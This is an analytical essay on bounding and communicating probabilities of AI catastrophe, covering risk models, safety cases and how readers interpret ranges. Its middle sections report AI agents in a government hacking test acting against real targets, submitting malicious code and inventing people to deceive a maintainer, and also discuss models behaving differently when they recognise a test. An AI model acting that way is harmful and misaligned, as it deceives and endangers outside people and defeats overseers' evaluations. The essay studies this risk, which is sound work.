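*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks, with phishing as a case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. The aim is to calculate the probability that a threat crosses a set limit, so that the result can trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

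Such a network can represent dependence between the steps of an attack and include the effects of defences. But its probability tables grow quickly as a variable's causes increase. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts must supply most of these numbers with little data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

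*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the method closest to probability bounds. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, for example one for each order of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Wisakanto and colleagues compare these bands with probability bounds analysis and argue that precise figures would be unjustified where historical data are scarce or absent.

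A probability band gives bounds only if the assessor has ruled out the values outside it. If she chose "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100" because her best guess was 1 in 300, the risk could still be above 1 in 100. If she meant 1 in 100 as an upper limit, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one of ten such risks occurs is at most 10%.

Wisakanto and colleagues also try to improve coverage, which upper bounds need most. Assessors work through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, rather than starting with well-known scenarios. They trace pathways forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. This should find more pathways than an unstructured list would, but it doesn't bound the probability of the pathways it misses. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving ample room in the estimate for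 risks nobody has foreseen.

### Do the models give lower bounds?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It suggests that many current methods may in effect give lower-bound estimates, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk. According to the paper, such estimates are useful for finding the main risk pathways or comparing precautions, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound or a worst case.

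An estimate that leaves out some scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk only if the analysts use a defensible lower figure for each step in the scenarios it includes. Suppose a model instead uses experts' central estimates and gives its scenarios a combined probability of 2%. If the correct figure for those scenarios is 0.5%, and everything else adds another 0.5%, the total is 1%, which is less than the supposed lower bound.

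The workshop paper also reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the relationship between every pair of parameters takes a lot of work, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45.

A small example shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the probability of completing each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, depending on what AI systems can do:

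| | Parameters independent | All high or all low together |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a completed attack | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Chance that the probability is 6.4%, the highest value | 12.5% | 50% |

Assuming independence halves the average and makes the worst case look four times less likely. But it may also overestimate the attack's chance of success if an early step alerts the defenders and makes later steps harder, so it doesn't produce a reliable lower bound either.

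The researchers recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging their results. Averaging may improve an estimate, but the analyst should take the highest result as an upper bound, as with rival formulas in probability bounds analysis. Even the highest result can be too low if all the models omit the same pathway. Insurers compare flood models with records of floods, but no one can check these models' predictions against a record of AI catastrophes. The workshop paper instead suggests testing parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a particular task.

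### What 10 runs out of 122 support

Tests can measure how often an AI system does something under known conditions. For example, *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that AISI gave to seven AI models on simulated networks. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst one, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

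Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from the rate at which 10 or more affected runs would happen only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which 10 or fewer would. The same method gives intervals for the individual models:

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10–36% |
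| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1–15% |
| The other five together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

The combined rate is specific to AISI's mix of models. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, the expected rate would have been closer to 21%.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained line of activity. The 122 runs contain less information than the same number of independent runs would, so the intervals are too narrow.

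Even so, reporting an interval would improve on much current practice. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed bias tests of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results included no estimate of variability.

The rate holds only for AISI's test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the wider internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

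Later experiments suggest that the rate can vary greatly with the conditions. In October 2026, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the record of the incident, and the model began the attack in 83% of the replays, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0–13% of replays. The 83% is consistent with the 21% from the original runs because the replays started when an attack was already close. An analyst can't use either figure as the rate for ordinary use.

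### From a test rate to a catastrophe

Tests cover only some of the conditions in which people will use a system. Suppose the tested conditions make up 99% of future use, and the system takes some dangerous action in at most 0.1% of those uses. If there is no known bound on the rate in the other 1%, the overall bound is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. More testing under the same conditions can't bring this bound below 1%.

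**Evaluation awareness.** AI systems can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently in it. A system that behaves safely only in tests could pass any number of them. With each pass, the rule of three, or any other formula for records without failures, would give a smaller upper bound on the failure rate in tests, but that bound wouldn't apply to ordinary use.

A test can also overstate the attack rate in ordinary use. In follow-up experiments, AISI found that Mythos 5 justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that real targets were simulated, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. An agent that attacks because it treats everything as a test might attack less often where nothing suggests a test. But when AISI edited the model's summary of its work to state that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, the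 attack rate did not fall. The evidence doesn't establish whether the rate in ordinary use would be higher or lower than in the test, so neither end of the test interval can serve as a bound on it.

**Model updates.** A bound for one model may not apply to its successors. In December 2026, AISI published results from tests on a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the target systems, whereas two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). If the older model had failed 30 times in a row, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 10% on its success rate. That bound would have been valid for the older model but badly wrong for the newer ones.

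The test conditions limit what can be concluded from these successes, as they did for the failures. The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The results are therefore not evidence that the newer models could break into any well-defended company.

Any one of a very large number of uses could cause a catastrophe. Suppose people will run a system a million times, and a safety team wants to limit the probability of a catastrophe to 1%. By the union bound, it's enough to show that each run has at most a one in 100 million chance of causing one. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300 million test runs without a dangerous action to support that figure with 95% confidence.

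Evidence about later steps can reduce the number of clean runs needed. If at most one dangerous action in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, 300,000 clean runs would be enough. AISI's incident provides some of this evidence, since human reviewers stopped the malicious code. But AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

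### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The workshop paper notes that safety cases aren't designed to cover every risk or to produce probabilities, and recommends using the results of risk models as evidence within them. For a safety case to support an upper bound, its authors would have to state at least the following assumptions:

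- The list of pathways is complete, or the rest have a stated upper bound.
- Each pathway contains at least one step whose probability is limited, given that the earlier steps have happened.
- The system behaves in use as it did in tests, including when nothing suggests a test.
- The model, its tools, its safeguards and its users' access stay the same until the next review.
- The argument contains no other serious error.

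Often the most promising way to meet the second condition is to show that a system can't do something a pathway requires. If it can't complete a necessary step of an attack even with its safeguards off, analysts don't need to know how often attackers will try. They must allow for better tools, larger budgets and human help, all of which AISI says could have improved the results on its simulated network. They must also renew the argument for each new model.

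The authors could then add up the chances that an assumption fails, as the European Food Safety Authority's assessors do with their inputs. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe with every assumption holding is at most 0.1%. With invented chances of failure, the calculation might look like this:

| Assumption | Probability that it fails |
|---|---|
| Complete list of pathways | At most 3% |
| One limited step in each pathway | At most 1% |
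| Same behaviour in tests and in use | At most 2% |
| No important changes before review | At most 1% |
| No other serious error | At most 1% |

The probability that at least one assumption fails is at most 8%, so the probability of a catastrophe is at most 0.1% + 8%, or 8.1%. Lowering the 0.1% would barely change this bound. If a failed assumption would lead to a catastrophe at most one time in 20, the bound would fall to 0.1% + 8%/20, or 0.5%. The one-in-20 limit needs separate evidence, for example that safeguards would still work if the tests had been misleading.

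Someone must also check whether the assumptions remain true. The workshop's participants favoured recording the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it, and reviewing the model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. They also thought that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains why independence matters. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't specify how to calculate it. If companies may choose the method, they can choose one that puts their systems in a lower risk category, which the paper calls "risk hacking".

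## Should AI catastrophe estimates be reported as bounds?

Suppose a government asks a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills at least a million people by 2040 if current laws stay in force. The panel can defend a lower bound of 0.2%, based on one well-understood pathway, and an upper bound of 10%, based on a safety case with stated assumptions. If the members had to act on a single number, they would use 2%. The panel has to decide which of these figures to publish.

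Officials are considering three precautions, each with its own decision threshold. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Precaution | Decision threshold | Given 2% | Given 0.2–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of AI incidents | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Licences for the most capable systems | 1% | Adopt | Open |
| A five-year pause in development | 15% | Reject | Reject |

### In favour of bounds

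The bounds settle two of the three decisions, so officials need the 2% only for the third. Aryeh Englander, a graduate student who works on estimates of AI risk, recommends starting from the decisions in this way. In a comment on Gary Marcus's 2023 essay *p(doom)*, he suggests working out the thresholds first, then finding the range of plausible probabilities, and stopping if no threshold falls inside it. (Englander himself leans towards describing the range with a second layer of probabilities, not with bounds alone.)

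A single number can also look better founded than it is. Marcus quotes Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher who had calculated a 19% probability of doom and told her audience not to pay much attention to it, because she might change it the next day. If her answers would usually fall between 10% and 30%, officials would learn more from that range than from 19%. As a Bayesian could point out, a belief may be precise today and different tomorrow, but officials who see only "19%" can't tell how easily it might change.

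People with very different estimates can also agree on a bound. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%, so a typical member of either could accept "at least 0.1%". That bound is enough to justify any precaution whose probability threshold is lower than 0.1%. Such agreement would make a policy easier to pass, but it isn't evidence that the bound is right.

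### In favour of a single number

Officials must still decide about licences, since doing nothing is also a decision. If the panel publishes only its bounds, officials could apply a worst-case rule, which favours licences, or guess where the probability lies. They know less about AI than the panel does, so the panel's estimate of 2% would probably be a better guide than their guess. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding makes forecasts less accurate, which supports this argument, but only for events a few months away.

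The argument assumes that the members believe the probability is near 2%. Some may have named a number only because someone asked for one. The panel can ask them whether they think the probability is above 1%. If they do, they can report "above 1%, in our judgement", and officials can introduce licences without a point estimate. But the panel would have to repeat this for every threshold, and insurers, companies and other governments will have thresholds the panel doesn't know about. A point estimate avoids this problem because each of them can compare it with their own threshold.

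Critics also object that honest bounds on AI catastrophe will be too wide to help. The panel set its upper bound at 10%, but if its members couldn't limit the probability of pathways that nobody has modelled, that bound would be 100%, and their report would settle only the decision about incident reporting. Officials might reasonably ignore a report that leaves every expensive decision open. Yet the 2% figure would rule out a pause only if officials trusted the members' opinion about pathways the members had never examined, and the evidence would be equally weak whichever figure the panel published.

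A wide range also lets each side quote the end it prefers. Supporters of a pause would cite "up to 10%", and opponents "as low as 0.2%". Single numbers don't prevent this, because each side can quote the expert whose estimate it prefers. With a published interval, readers can at least see which end a campaigner left out.

### Should such probabilities guide policy at all?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not base policy on these estimates. They start from legitimacy. A state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it needs reasons that could persuade a sceptic. They see three ways to give reasons for a probability:

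- A forecaster can use similar past cases, as car insurers do. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these bears on whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent system.
- She can use a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can extrapolate to large ones because impacts follow known physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.
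- She can use her own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, with no quantitative models behind them.

A forecaster might instead point to her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

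These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only 1% of the questions are about events with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, around 1,000 would be enough for the logarithmic score. Testers would need only a few hundred independent questions to catch a bigger exaggeration, such as saying 1% about risks that are really one in a million. The better objection is that skill on such questions may not carry over to AI.

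Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They don't examine reasons estimates might be too low, since they believe the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Opponents can answer that permitting a dangerous technology also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them.

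They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

Marcus had already answered the general claim that nobody can estimate the risk. He thinks people who make it confuse what we can know with what can happen. Nobody can estimate the probability that synthetic biology will kill everyone, but we should still take precautions against it. He doubts that humans will go extinct soon and worries more about disasters that kill 1% of the population.

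Marcus's reply shows that a missing estimate isn't evidence of safety, but it doesn't show how much governments should spend on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody can estimate the risk of an alien invasion either, and governments don't worry much about it. To treat AI differently, officials need some reason to think its risk is higher, and such a reason amounts to a rough lower bound.

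A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. The reader suggests that governments should also check whether a policy helps if the risk is high.

In effect, the essay tests policies at the bottom of a range, while the reader wants to test them at both ends. In the panel's example, incident reporting has a threshold of 0.1%, so it would fail the essay's test unless it had other benefits. A policy with a higher expected value than the alternatives at both 0.2% and 10% also has a higher one at every probability in between, so officials can choose it without a point estimate.

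Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments are therefore better reasons for wide bounds than for ignoring bounds. A bound may also make it easier to give the reasons they demand. A sceptic can examine the pathway that supports "at least 0.2%", but an estimate of "2%" may be based only on the members' judgement.

### How readers interpret ranges

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

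Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21.

These results support reporting a point estimate with a range more than reporting a range alone. One of the experiments, with 1,200 people, compared several ways of reporting a fall in unemployment. Reporting it as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but reporting it as "between 17,000 and 215,000" reduced trust by about a third of a standard deviation.

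Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Those who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain, but their trust didn't fall significantly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly at most, and did not affect trust in the source.

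All these experiments used statistics about the present or recent past, not forecasts of an unprecedented event. Research on environmental health risks gave more mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty or competence and 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. An experiment about a hypothetical terrorist attack is closer to the AI case. Readers found the source about equally credible whether it gave a point or a range, but when they judged the forecast in hindsight, they found the source more credible if it had given a range.

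Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, asked people how they pictured the values inside a range. About as many participants thought all the values were equally probable as thought the central ones were more probable. About a tenth thought the ends were the most probable. The answers were similar for ranges of probabilities and ranges of quantities such as temperature. When the range came with a best estimate, more people thought the central values were more probable.

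In these studies, more numerate people were also more likely to judge values near the centre of an interval as more probable. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate people were more likely to treat all values as equally probable, so communicators can't assume that expert readers will interpret an interval the same way.

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two further studies in which readers' motives and worldviews influenced where in a range they thought the true value lay. Numeracy and reasoning ability didn't explain the effect, but it weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

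That remedy is harder to apply to probability bounds. A communicator can draw a curve to show that central values are more probable, but a credal set has no such curve. The panel would have to explain that it isn't claiming any probability between 0.2% and 10% is more likely to be right than another, and none of these experiments tested whether readers understand that.

*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* summarises earlier research as showing that readers consider the upper limit of a range the most reliable estimate. Figures in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) suggest that only a minority do. It reports that 22% of participants in one study focused on the highest value, and 20% in another chose a value at one of the extremes.

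One-sided bounds have a stronger effect on readers. Hart and colleagues describe experiments by Hohle and Teigen on climate forecasts, in which most people who read "over 30%" thought of a probability close to 30%, although the phrase allows anything up to 100%. "More than" drew attention to reasons the event might happen and suggested its probability was rising. "Less than" did the opposite. Hart and colleagues therefore tell assessors to give both ends of a probability range, even when one end is 100%, but they found no study that tested whether this helps.

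Before writing the guidance, EFSA commissioned focus groups with 39 people, including officials, campaigners, industry representatives and members of the public. Nobody in the public group preferred a range, and only one person in each of the other groups did. Of the seven people in the public group, five preferred "about an 80% chance" and two preferred a statement in words alone.

In a follow-up online survey with more than 1,900 responses, 96% of respondents thought communicating uncertainty was at least helpful, but the survey did not compare ranges directly with single numbers. Both studies measured what people liked, which may differ from what they understood. Hart and colleagues advise against words such as "about" because readers interpret them in different ways.

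### Four ways to report the panel's estimate

| Format | Wording | What officials can conclude | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | "2%" | Adopt reporting and licences; reject a pause | Readers can't tell a guess from a well-supported figure |
| Point with range | "2% (0.2–10%)" | The same, but the case for licences depends on the panel's judgement | Readers may take the range for a statistical margin of error |
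| Interval | "0.2–10%" | Adopt reporting; reject a pause; licences remain open | Readers may assume the midpoint, about 5% |
| One-sided bound with a threshold | "At least 0.2%, above the 0.1% at which reporting is worth its cost" | Adopt reporting | Readers may assume "about 0.2%" and dismiss the other precautions |

People can also interpret the same point estimate very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

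The interval seems to favour neither granting nor refusing licences, but readers may still infer an answer from it. Someone who thinks all values in the range are equally probable will settle on about 5%, as will someone who favours the centre. That is well above the 1% threshold and more than twice the panel's own 2%. If the members do think the probability is near 2%, they should publish that estimate with the range to prevent this mistake. Otherwise, publishing a point estimate would only replace the readers' guess with another.

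The one-sided bound requires the least evidence, because the panel doesn't have to limit the probability of pathways it hasn't modelled. Hart and colleagues suggest giving a probability for a second, more extreme value to reduce the tendency to fix on one number. For example, the panel could add a lower bound on the probability of a disaster that kills ten million people.

Tying a bound to a threshold also requires officials to know the threshold, which depends on how well a precaution works. If licences prevented only a fifth as much of the loss as officials assumed, the threshold would rise from 1% to 5%, and even the panel's 2% would no longer justify licences. If experts choose the threshold themselves, they are making part of the policy decision, which EFSA leaves to officials.

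### What to state with any of these figures

Hart and colleagues ask communicators to state the event, population, region and period a probability refers to. For AI, "catastrophe" needs to be defined by a number of deaths or some other threshold, since surveys have used the word for very different events.

They also ask for the conditions on which the estimate depends. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this is difficult for AI. An astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so a future with no safety measures isn't realistic. The panel should name the laws and practices it assumes will continue.

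Readers also need to know whose judgement the figure represents. EFSA prefers "the experts are 90% certain" to "a 90% probability" because the first wording shows that the number is a judgement, not a frequency. Communicators must still prevent readers from thinking that 90% of the experts agreed.

EFSA recommends telling the general public how certain the more probable outcome is. The panel would therefore say it was 90–99.8% certain that no disaster would happen. This is accurate but draws attention away from the outcome the precautions are meant to prevent, so the panel should also give the probability of a disaster.

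Finally, each bound needs its own explanation, because the evidence for the lower one may have no bearing on the upper one. Lohn's brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes two extra questions about the evidence for and against a risk, and the answers would provide much of this explanation. The panel should also say whether its bounds are meant to include every probability it considers reasonable or are percentiles from a simulation.

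A complete statement might read:

> We, the ten members of the panel, judge that the probability of AI causing a disaster that kills at least a million people worldwide by 2040 is between 0.2% and 10%, if current laws stay in force. The lower bound rests on one pathway, an AI-assisted biological attack, for which we could defend a minimum probability at every step. The upper bound assumes that pathways nobody has modelled add at most 5 percentage points. This assumption is our opinion, and we have no test to support it. If we had to act on one number, most of us would use 2%.
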